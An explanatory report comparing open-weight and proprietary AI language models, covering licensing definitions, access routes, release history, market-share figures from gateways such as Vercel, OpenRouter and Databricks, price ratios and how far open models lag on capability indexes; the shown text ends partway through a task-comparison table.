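# Open-weight and proprietary AI models: market share, reasons for adoption and the debate over restricting releases

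## What open-weight and proprietary models are, and how customers get them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. A proprietary, or closed, model runs only on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers pay to send it requests. Both kinds include large language models, which write text and code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are the best-known proprietary families. Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM), but Meta, Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI have also published weights.

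Open-weight and proprietary models compete for many of the same customers. The basic difference is who can run the model. Much of what buyers weigh, such as price, privacy and control, depends on this difference. It is also why some governments and safety researchers worry that nobody can take back a model once it is published.

### Weights, tokens and other basic terms

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The weights are the strengths of the connections between those units. In training, an algorithm feeds the network huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network predicts badly. The finished weights are stored as a file of numbers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions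 of dollars. The file for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026) and fits on a single large hard drive. Much of the argument about publishing weights starts from the fact that they are very expensive to make but very cheap to copy.

Inference means running the trained model to get an output. Each run costs money because the computer has to do arithmetic with the weights for each piece of text, and the cost depends partly on the model's size. Open-weight models range from less than 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, is near the top with 2.8 trillion, but its "mixture of experts" design activates only about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

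Sellers usually charge for inference by the token, which is a short word or part of a word. When K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October 2026, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those prices, a request with 3,000 tokens of instructions and documents costs 1.6 cents if the answer is 1,000 tokens long.

Software sends such requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's program use a model running on another company's machines. A firm can build a customer-service chatbot this way without having access to the weights.

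Fine-tuning is further training on a user's own data, such as a hospital's radiology images. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it. Customers of a proprietary model can do so only if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Even then, the developer keeps the adjusted weights.

A model is the trained network, while a product usually combines one or more models with other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a product that includes several models, a chat window, content filters and web access.

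### Open weights and open source

A model is open-weight if members of the public can download its weights and run them. This is true whatever the licence terms, and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight", though company announcements and news stories often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, issued an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under it, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system (including the code that filtered the data), and "data information", a description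 of all the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must include where the data came from, how the developer selected and labelled it, and where others can get the parts that are public or for sale.

The definition does not require developers to release the training data itself. Developers cannot share some of this data, and the Open Source Initiative argued in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) welcomed the standard but described the data-sharing requirement as still contentious.

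Hardly any prominent release meets even the compromise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found none that came with the required data information. Most fully open models come from research groups. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists EleutherAI's Pythia and the OLMo family from the research institute Ai2, which Lambert helped to build. It places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway to fully open, since Nvidia releases much but not all of their training data.

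Licences add to the confusion. DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence, and gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight release of 2025) carries the Apache 2.0 licence, both of them approved open-source licences for software. But a licence only settles what people may do with the files they receive. It does not oblige the developer to supply the files that are missing. In the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the organisation observed that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry an approved licence, and added that this does not make them open source AI. (The legal footing of these licences is also uncertain. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, it is not settled law that copyright covers weights at all.)

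A company can run a model, or fine-tune it on its own documents, with the weights alone. Researchers who want to know why the model behaves as it does, and auditors looking for harmful material in the training data, also need the parts that the developer has not released.

### The routes to a customer

A customer can get at a model in four main ways, and a proprietary developer can offer only the first two.

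| Route | Kinds of model | Who earns the money | Who receives the customer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API or app | Both | The developer | The developer |
| A cloud partner, under contract with the developer | Both | The cloud company and the developer, as they agree | The cloud company, and the developer if the contract allows |
| A third-party host, using published weights | Open-weight only | The host; the developer only if the licence or a separate deal provides for it | The host |
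| Self-hosting | Open-weight only | Whoever sells or rents out the hardware; usually not the developer | Nobody outside, on the customer's own machines; on rented ones, the data sits with the landlord |

The same model can be offered in several of these ways at once. Amazon released Ergo, its open-weight model for software engineering, on 1 December 2026. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can use it through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, or download the weights and run them on their own hardware. Amazon earns money on every request made through Bedrock but may earn nothing from customers who run the model themselves.

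Developers of open-weight models sometimes seek a share of what other companies earn by hosting them. In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from Kimi K3 on their clouds, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Such a deal would make a third-party host much more like a cloud partner.

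Self-hosting differs from the other routes because the customer's data can stay on its own servers. A company that runs Kimi this way sends nothing to Moonshot, Kimi's developer, and Bengio and colleagues count this control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights. Mozilla notes that proprietary providers include security certification, support for American health-privacy rules and "zero data retention" (the provider does not store requests after answering them) by default. These terms limit what the provider keeps, but the customer still has to send each request to the provider's machines.

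The largest models are hard to self-host. RedMonk considers K3 too big to run locally in practice, while IBM designs its Granite models, which have 30 billion parameters or fewer, largely to run on companies' own premises.

Customers also use two kinds of intermediary. Hugging Face, which Nvidia bought in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion, is the main public library of weights, with more than 3 million models. OpenRouter is a gateway that gives developers a single connection to hundreds of models from dozens of providers and passes each request to whoever runs the chosen model. Gateways can record which models their customers use, so their logs have become a popular source of market-share figures. These logs don't cover models that companies run on their own servers, and outsiders have no way to record that use.

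### Hard cases

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but Moonshot AI's licence restricts who can sell access to it. A company that runs a "model as a service" business and takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months, including its affiliates' revenue, must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. The threshold counts all revenue, not just revenue from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* called it "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Zhipu's threshold for GLM-5.3 is much higher; Lambert reports a security review for companies above $10 billion. K3 is still an open-weight model, because the public can download and run it. It is not open source, which requires the freedom to use a model for any purpose without asking permission. In practice, the clause stops big cloud providers from hosting K3 without an agreement but doesn't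 affect most self-hosting. For example, a manufacturer with billions in sales can run K3 for its own staff without signing anything.

Some developers call a model open-weight before they release its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* called the model "our most capable 3T-class open-weight model", but when it launched on 23 October, customers could reach it only through Moonshot's own services. It was proprietary for twelve days, until Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Meta never released the promised weights of Behemoth, the largest model it planned for its Llama family. RedMonk puts the usual delay at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for American ones, when those weights are released at all. A model is therefore best counted as open-weight from the day its weights can be downloaded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka,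 2026) does this, and Mozilla's ranking chart has a separate category for weights that developers have promised but not released.

Some developers offer both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and published gpt-oss in 2025 while continuing to sell closed models. Google keeps Gemini closed and publishes Gemma, a smaller family that it trains on Gemini's outputs, a method called distillation. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in spring 2026 and later promised to open it, and by December Amazon (2026) was listing a "Muse Spark Open" among Ergo's open-weight rivals. The open or closed label therefore applies to a particular model and version, and it will often be wrong if applied to a whole company or brand. Researchers who ask firms only whether they use "Google" or "Meta" models cannot sort the answers into open and closed.

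In the last case, a closed product is built on an open model. A start-up might download Qwen, fine-tune it on its own data, keep the new weights to itself and sell a coding assistant, all of which the Apache licence on many Qwen models permits. The start-up's version is proprietary because nobody else can download it, though Qwen itself remains open-weight. The assistant's users may not know which model it runs on. Moonshot tries to prevent this with its own model by requiring any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Lambert remarks that branding clauses of this kind have largely never stuck. An assistant like the start-up's can defensibly be counted as open use, based on the underlying model, or as closed use, based on the product.

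### Main releases, 2023 to December 2026

Publishing weights predates selling access to them. RedMonk traces the practice to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT in 2018. In 2019, however, OpenAI held back GPT-2 for nine months over fears of spam and offensive output. The list below gives the main open-weight releases since 2023, by the date their weights came out.

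- February 2023: Meta's LLaMA became a common starting point for academic research.
- July 2023: Llama 2 followed, well behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the combined score in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*
- December 2023: Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, raised hopes of an open model at the level of GPT-4.
- July 2024: Llama 3.1 405B finally closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, by SemiAnalysis' reckoning.
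- December 2024: DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o on the same score.
- January 2025: DeepSeek R1, which works through a problem in written steps before answering, performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests.
- August 2025: gpt-oss, in two sizes, was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2.
- July 2026: Kimi K3 reached the level of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a widely used index, eleven days after going on sale through Moonshot's platform.
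- October 2026: Mistral Large 4 gave Europe an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).
- November 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro took the lead among open-weight models and still held it on 3 December.
- December 2026: Amazon's Ergo became the strongest American open-weight model.

On 3 December 2026 the best publicly available proprietary model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best proprietary models.

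## Market share by tokens, spending, companies and downloads

In June 2026, open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens that passed through the AI gateway run by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps for software developers. They accounted for just under 4% of spending on the gateway, and about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports all three figures, and any of them could fairly be called the market share of open models. Published figures differ mostly because they measure different things among different customers.

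### Four ways to count

Token share is the fraction of all tokens in a dataset that were processed by a given kind of model. It measures how much text the models process, which is not quite the same as how much people use them. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, calling other software as it goes) uses tokens very fast because it usually receives its growing history again at every step. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026), 22.2% of requests on the company's gateway in April 2026 ended with a call to other software, but these carried 58.9% of the tokens. They therefore used about five times as many tokens per request as the rest. A model that wins agent work can gain a lot of token share without gaining many users. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many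 tokens per request as its predecessor K2.5 from the start.

Spend share is the fraction of money spent on a given kind of model, measured from actual bills or estimated from list prices. It is the better guide to who earns revenue. But a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers pays only for machines and electricity, so its use of the model is not counted.

The share of companies using a model counts each company once, whether it sends the model 1% of its requests or all of them. Most large users run many models, so these shares add up to far more than 100%. On Vercel's gateway, teams that made more than 10 million requests in April regularly used an average of 35 models. A team like that very likely uses at least one open-weight model.

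Download counts measure how often people or programs fetch a model's files from a site such as Hugging Face. Nobody can download a proprietary model, so the counts only allow comparisons between open-weight models.

### Vercel's monthly series

Vercel publishes the most regular public series that covers both tokens and spending. Its gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month. The edition published in May 2026 drew on data from more than 200,000 teams, mainly developers who build AI into websites, apps and agents.

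Open-weight models processed less than 10% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in December 2025, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Vercel put the share at 11% in April 2026, 29% in June and 36% in July. It reached 56% in August, when open-weight models processed more tokens than closed models for the first time, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). The October edition of Vercel's index put the share above 70%, according to *Vercel-Index* (heise online, 2026). That figure should describe September, because each edition covers the previous month.

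Kitson gives April's share as 13%, not 11%. Vercel warns that it may revise figures for earlier months, which probably explains the difference. In the May edition, which covers April, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for 87% of tokens. That leaves about 13% for all other labs, open or closed, which is a rough ceiling on the share.

The daily figures vary a lot. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) lists 28.4% for 24 June and a record 62% for 22 August. That record was six percentage points above the August average, so a headline based on a single day can easily overstate the month's figure.

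Until July, DeepSeek accounted for almost all of the rise in open-weight models' token share. Its share of the gateway's tokens grew from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July, a gain of at least 24 points, while open-weight models as a group gained 25 points. DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4 Flash, processed nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens in July, more than any other model.

Open-weight models' share of spending rose later than their share of tokens, and for a different reason. It stayed below 4% in every month from April to June, even as their token share nearly tripled, then rose to 8.6% in July and 14% in August. Vercel traced the July increase to Kimi K3 and to GLM 5.2 from Zhipu (which also trades as Z.ai), two models built for long agent tasks and priced at more than eleven times DeepSeek's rate per token. DeepSeek's share of spending barely moved. The growth in token share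 thus came mostly from one very cheap model, while the growth in spending share came from considerably more expensive open-weight models.

Anthropic still received 64% of spending through the gateway in August, and Kitson reports that its share had been at least 61% in every month since December.

### What the two shares imply about price

Token share and spend share together give the relative price of an open token. Suppose that customers run T tokens in a month and spend M dollars on them. Open-weight models have a share q of the tokens and a share s of the spending. The average open token then costs sM/qT, and the average closed token costs (1 − s)M/(1 − q)T. Dividing the open price by the closed price cancels M and T, which leaves

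r = [s / (1 − s)] / [q / (1 − q)]

For July, s is 0.086 and q is 0.36, so r is 0.094 divided by 0.5625, or about 0.17, which means the average open token cost about a sixth as much as the average closed one. For August, s is 0.14 and q is 0.56, so r falls to about 0.13. Vaughan-Nichols gave the inverse of the August ratio, reporting that closed tokens were about 7.8 times as expensive as open ones. June's ratio was at most about 0.10, since the spend share was just under 4%.

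(Dividing s by q directly gives something else, namely the open price relative to the average of all tokens. That was 0.24 in July. The two are easy to confuse, and the gap between them widens as open models' share grows.)

Reading r as a price comparison takes several assumptions. Both shares have to cover the same requests and sort them into open and closed in the same way. Spending has to be what customers actually paid, but Vercel uses list prices. r also compares average prices per token, so it reflects which models customers chose as well as what sellers charge. A customer who moves from an expensive closed model to a cheap closed one raises r even if no price has changed. r also doesn't measure the cost of finishing a task, because a cheaper model may need more tokens or more attempts. Rounding could put the August ratio anywhere from 0.12 to 0.14 and July's between 0.16 and 0.17,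 so it can't explain the drop between the two months.

The same shares help to explain why the gateway's average price fell by 13.6% in July and another 23.2% in August. If June's average price is set at 100, the average price of a closed token rose from about 123 in July to 130 in August, while that of an open token fell from about 21 to 17. The move from closed to open tokens was large enough to account for the whole August fall by itself.

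The formula can also estimate the share of spending from the share of tokens. If open-weight models had 70% of tokens in September and r was between its July and August values, they received roughly 23% to 28% of spending that month. This is an extrapolation, and a new expensive model, whether open-weight or proprietary, could make it wrong. At August's ratio, open-weight models would need about 89% of tokens to receive half of spending.

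### OpenRouter and Databricks

The OpenRouter gateway had a higher open share than Vercel's well before the summer. Open-weight models processed about a third of its tokens in late 2025. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a tracker built on OpenRouter's daily figures, shows proprietary labs leading 60 to 40 in March 2026 and open-weight labs leading by the same margin in mid-June. It covers the ten labs with the most traffic, which together handled about 6 trillion tokens a day in mid-June. At that rate, they would handle about 180 trillion a month, well above Vercel's volume.

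On 2 June, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz put open models' share of OpenRouter tokens at 69.1%, about two weeks before the tracker showed 60%. The difference probably reflects their different methods. Tunguz counted only tokens that OpenRouter's rankings attribute to named models. The tracker covers only ten labs and classifies models by lab, so it can count an open-weight model from a mainly proprietary company as closed. Both methods give open models a majority, but neither is precise enough for the gap to mean much.

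Some reports track Chinese models instead of open-weight ones. The two categories overlap heavily, but Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, and some open-weight developers are not Chinese. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* reports that Chinese labs account for more than half of OpenRouter's usage, up from about 2% in mid-2025, with DeepSeek at 3 trillion tokens a day and Tencent at 1.8 trillion.

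Databricks, which sells data storage and analysis to large companies, also runs a gateway, and its AI Index covers thousands of enterprises. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. The comparison includes only models that Databricks hosts and classifies each model individually rather than by developer, so OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma count as open, while GPT and Gemini count as proprietary.

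In July, the open share was 7.3% at Databricks and 36% at Vercel. By November, Databricks had roughly reached Vercel's June level. Large companies may follow developers by about five months, which would make sense because they need more approvals before changing supplier. This is only a plausible reading, since Databricks and Vercel count differently and the Databricks series is only a few months old.

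### Surveys and expense records

Surveys reach companies that don't use a gateway. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, has the longest-running series on enterprise use. It put the share of open-weight models at 19% in 2024, 13% in mid-2025 and 11% in late 2025. The 13% figure comes from a survey of more than 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) attributed the decline to 13% partly to a slowdown in breakthroughs from Western open-weight labs, and found that enterprise spending was consolidating around a few high-performing closed models.

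In Menlo's breakdown by company, Anthropic had 40% of enterprise spending in late 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to a summary by the blogger kcalhoon. All other companies, including those with open models and those with closed ones, shared the remaining 12%.

The decline in open models' share is less certain than its low level. With 150 respondents, a yes-or-no share of 13% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Menlo's figure is not a yes-or-no share, so the margin is only a guide, but it suggests that the drop from 19% to 13% could be partly noise and that the drop from 13% to 11% is very weak evidence of a decline. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, the company that led in its surveys. That doesn't make its numbers wrong, and data from Vercel, which has no such stake, also showed a low share, with open models below 10% of tokens at about the same time.

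The share of companies using open models is much higher when any use counts. *What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship* (Tunguz, 2025), a survey of people who build AI products, found that 70% of teams used open-source models in some capacity. The chart's caption gives 350 of 413 teams, or 85%, so the 70% figure is uncertain. Both figures are far above Vercel's one in eight enterprise customers seven months later. Tunguz's survey includes teams that tried Llama on one internal tool or run a small model on their own machines, while Vercel's figure covers only models that its enterprise customers run in production through its gateway.

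Expense records don't rely on people's estimates of their own use. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, tracks what its customers spend on tokens and AI subscriptions, including direct payments to OpenAI and Anthropic that never pass through a gateway. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported in August that Ramp's data showed at least a minor shift towards open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated what American businesses buy. This is much closer to Vercel's spending figure of 14% than to the 56% Vercel recorded for the same month.

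### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks adoption of open-weight models by region and developer. Its April edition treats Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI as the leaders, and Nvidia, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu as new entrants. Figures from Vercel's gateway suggest a different order. Moonshot and Zhipu accounted for nearly all of the growth in open-weight spending there in July, and Qwen, Llama and Mistral do not appear in Vercel's open share.

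This is partly because a download is counted each time a model is fetched, however many people then use that copy. A hosting company may download Kimi K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers, while an automated testing system may download the same small model every time it runs. Small models also attract more downloads because anyone with a laptop can try one, and older models have had longer to accumulate them. *The ATOM Report* proposes a Relative Adoption Metric and applies it to new models, which raw totals would put at a disadvantage.

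Download counts are among the few pieces of public evidence of self-hosting. They also show which models researchers and hobbyists build on, but not how many tokens anyone ran afterwards.

### The series side by side

| Dataset | Who is counted | What is measured | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, tokens | Developers using its gateway; open means four labs | Token share | Under 10% (Dec 2025); 11%, later given as 13% (Apr 2026); 29% (Jun); 36% (Jul); 56% (Aug); over 70% (October edition) |
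| Vercel, spending | The same | Spend share at list prices | Under 4% (Apr to Jun 2026); 8.6% (Jul); 14% (Aug) |
| Vercel, companies | Enterprise customers of the gateway; open means any open-weight model | Share of companies | About 12.5% (Jun 2026) |
| OpenRouter | Developers using its gateway; methods vary | Token share | About 33% (late 2025); 40% (Mar 2026); 69% of named models (2 Jun); 60% among the top ten labs (mid-Jun) |
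| Databricks | Enterprises using models that Databricks hosts | Token share | 7.3% (Jul 2026); 30.9% (Nov) |
| Menlo Ventures | Surveyed technical leaders | Share of enterprise use | 19% (2024); 13% (mid-2025); 11% (late 2025) |
| Tunguz | Surveyed AI builders | Share of teams using any open model | 70% (Nov 2025) |
| Hugging Face | Anyone who fetches a model's files | Downloads | None possible, as closed models have no downloads |

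### What each dataset leaves out

Gateway data exclude requests that go directly to a developer, such as those a bank might send under its own contract with OpenAI or those people type into ChatGPT. The data probably leave out more use of proprietary models than of open-weight ones, because proprietary developers have the best-known apps and the largest direct contracts. But the data also leave out DeepSeek's own app, and outsiders don't have the figures to confirm which omission is larger.

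Companies that use a gateway also differ from those that don't. Gateways mainly attract customers by making it easy to compare models and switch between them, which takes one line of code on Vercel's. Companies that care most about price and are most willing to try an unfamiliar lab have the most reason to sign up. This selection should make the open share higher on gateways than in the wider market, and the effect may well be stronger at OpenRouter than at Databricks. Despite the growth he found on OpenRouter, Tunguz still described open models as a fraction of overall inference, and Constellation Research likewise warned against treating one gateway as the market.

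Self-hosting biases the data in the opposite direction, because gateways don't record it and expense records list its hardware costs as computers or cloud rental, without identifying the model. Only open-weight models can be missed this way, so gateway and spending data both understate their use by an unknown amount.

Vercel's definition of open adds further biases. In its token and spending shares, Vercel counts as open only the models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu serve themselves on the gateway. This leaves out Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss, as well as Kimi when another company hosts it. Vercel calls the definition conservative, and on the whole it is, but counting by lab can also overstate the open share. Moonshot started selling K3 on 16 July and released the weights eleven days later, so for those eleven days the index counted as open a model that nobody could yet download. All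 of Moonshot's models took 2.3% of the gateway's spending in July, so a stricter count would have lowered the 8.6% by less than 2.3 percentage points.

The spending figures are also less reliable because they use list prices. Many teams use Vercel's gateway with their own accounts at the model developers, and Vercel can't see what they pay, so it values every request at the published price. Databricks does the same for its spending charts. Large customers often negotiate discounts, and if proprietary developers give bigger ones than open-weight developers do, open models' true share of spending is higher than the index shows. Even so, closed models would have needed an average discount of about 84% in August, with no discount on open models, for spending on the two to be equal.

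Databricks' split between open and proprietary models leaves out requests that its gateway passes to outside providers. It therefore omits Claude requests that enterprises make through their own Anthropic accounts, even when those requests go through the Databricks gateway. It is hard to say how much this changes the result. Databricks and Vercel both earn money when customers use many models, and both have a commercial reason to publicise the growth of open ones.

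Surveys also go out of date quickly. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of July's tokens ran on models that had not been available there six months earlier. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models had a half-life of six weeks by November. A survey that takes three months to design, run and publish therefore describes models that customers have largely replaced. Menlo's last survey predates Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and the surge at the gateways, so it would be a mistake to quote its 11% as the enterprise share at the end of 2026.

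### Which claims hold up

Open-weight models gained share in 2026. Data from Vercel, OpenRouter and Databricks all show the increase, even though the three companies have different customers and define "open" differently. Ramp's expense records show a small move in the same direction. A steady bias in a source can make its estimate of the share wrong every month without distorting the trend.

The bias may change over time, though. Token volume on Vercel's gateway grew by 59% in July alone, and if new customers favoured cheap models more than existing ones did, the open share would rise even if no existing customer changed its habits. There is some evidence of this. Among teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both months, the median cost per token fell by 2.9% in July and 7.6% in August, compared with 13.6% and 23.2% for the whole gateway. Much of the shift must therefore have come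 from new customers or a few very heavy users.

Proprietary models still accounted for most spending in every dataset that measures it. They had 86% of estimated spending on Vercel's gateway in August 2026, three companies had 88% of the enterprise total in Menlo's survey in late 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI dominated Ramp's expense records in between. Because the survey and expense records show the same result, it does not depend on Vercel's list prices. It would be wrong only if companies spent very large sums on hardware for self-hosted models, which none of these datasets would capture.

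Open-weight models processed most of the tokens on OpenRouter from June and on Vercel's gateway from August, but less than a third of those at Databricks in November. None of the three companies can measure use of ChatGPT. The data therefore do not support the broader claim that most AI now runs on open-weight models. Use of closed models can also grow while their share falls. On Vercel's gateway in July, they lost seven percentage points of token share but processed about 43% more tokens than in June.

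## How far open-weight models trail, and on which tasks

In early December 2026, the best proprietary models still led the best open-weight ones on the main public capability indexes. Estimates of the lead range from about two to about ten months. They differ partly because researchers use different tests and partly because there are two ways to state the gap.

### Points and months

A gap in points is the best proprietary model's score minus the best open-weight model's score on the same day. A lag in months is the time since a proprietary model first reached the score that the best open-weight model has now. If the gap is G points, and the best proprietary score rose by an average of v points a month over the period of the lag, then the lag in months is

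L = G / v

The lag can therefore shrink while the gap in points grows. If an open-weight model is 6 points behind when proprietary scores are rising by 1 point a month, it trails by six months. If its successor a year later is 12 points behind, but proprietary scores are rising by 4 points a month, it trails by only three months. The gap in points matters to someone who needs the best available answer today, while the lag matters to a government that wants to know how soon anyone can download a new ability.

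Proprietary models improved faster as 2026 went on, at least on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In Raschka's comparison on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 and Amazon's Ergo with 323. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days before the comparison, and Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's 177 days before it. The top score therefore rose by roughly 14 points in the 84 days before September and by roughly 31 in the 93 days after. As a result, a lag of about three months equalled about twice as many points in December as at the start of September.

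The lag also grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses Artificial Analysis scores, puts the widest lag in its series at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 of December 2024. On the 17 tests in *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest a month later, around the release of DeepSeek R1.

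### The main measures

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from dozens of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical method. The method estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty together, so it can compare two models that were never run on the same test. Most scores come from Epoch AI's own runs or outside leaderboards, but Epoch AI uses developers' own figures for fourteen tests, most of them old.

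Epoch measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test scores, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This generous rule gives an average lag of four months, which grows to six if the open-weight model's score must be strictly higher. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

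How far Kimi K2.6 trails depends heavily on which rule is used. It scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, below the 153.5 Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, so on scores alone it was at least five months behind. But its plausible range runs from 148 to 159, so the generous rule could well count the two models as level.

Epoch had earlier estimated that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag had therefore lengthened slightly by early 2026. According to Mozilla, the gap on the index had narrowed to 5 points by 1 September.

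Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. According to its methodology, the company runs every model itself under the same conditions. The index suits comparisons between new models, but less so comparisons over time, because the company often changes the tests. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested it on 1 September, but 53 on a harder version by late October.

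One such change quadrupled Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to Claude Opus 5.5. On 23 October Willison reported a score of 55 for K3.1 Pro, two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three behind Opus 5.5. Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index, and K3.1 Pro scored 46 on it, against 57 for Astra and 58 for Opus 5.5. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported that the best models already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored only 32. K3.1 Pro's deficit was still 11 to 12 points in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

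The Progress Index gets around these changes by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty together, much as Epoch does. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from the release of the first publicly available proprietary model with an equal or higher score to the day the weights became public. The lags were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. They did not decline steadily, and Llama's lag in July 2024 was shorter than K3's two years later.

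Mozilla measured the lag with data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind in Mozilla's fit. The horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so this lag is 0.8 of a doubling, which means closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. This fits the 5-point ECI gap fairly well, because Epoch AI found when it launched the index that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the METR horizon.

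Mozilla concluded that the choice between open and closed models mattered mainly for tasks of 8 to 12 hours, because both kinds could do shorter tasks and neither could reliably do longer ones. Those figures are out of date because they are based on a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Mozilla also describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction.

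### The gap by task

Open-weight models trail by three or four months on average, but the lag varies widely between tasks. The scores below come from Mozilla's September comparison, Moonshot AI's launch page for K3.1 Pro and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Mozilla says that developers ran most of the tests behind its task scores themselves. Developers choose which tests to report and how to set up their own model, so their scores deserve less weight than an outside tester's.

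| Task | Test | Open-weight model | Proprietary model | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website coding | Frontend Code Arena | Kimi K3: 1679 Elo, first place at its debut | All lower | LMArena, using developers' votes |
| Terminal work | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 65.7% | Claude Opus 5.5: 66.4%; GPT-6 Astra: 58.2% | Moonshot published the scores |
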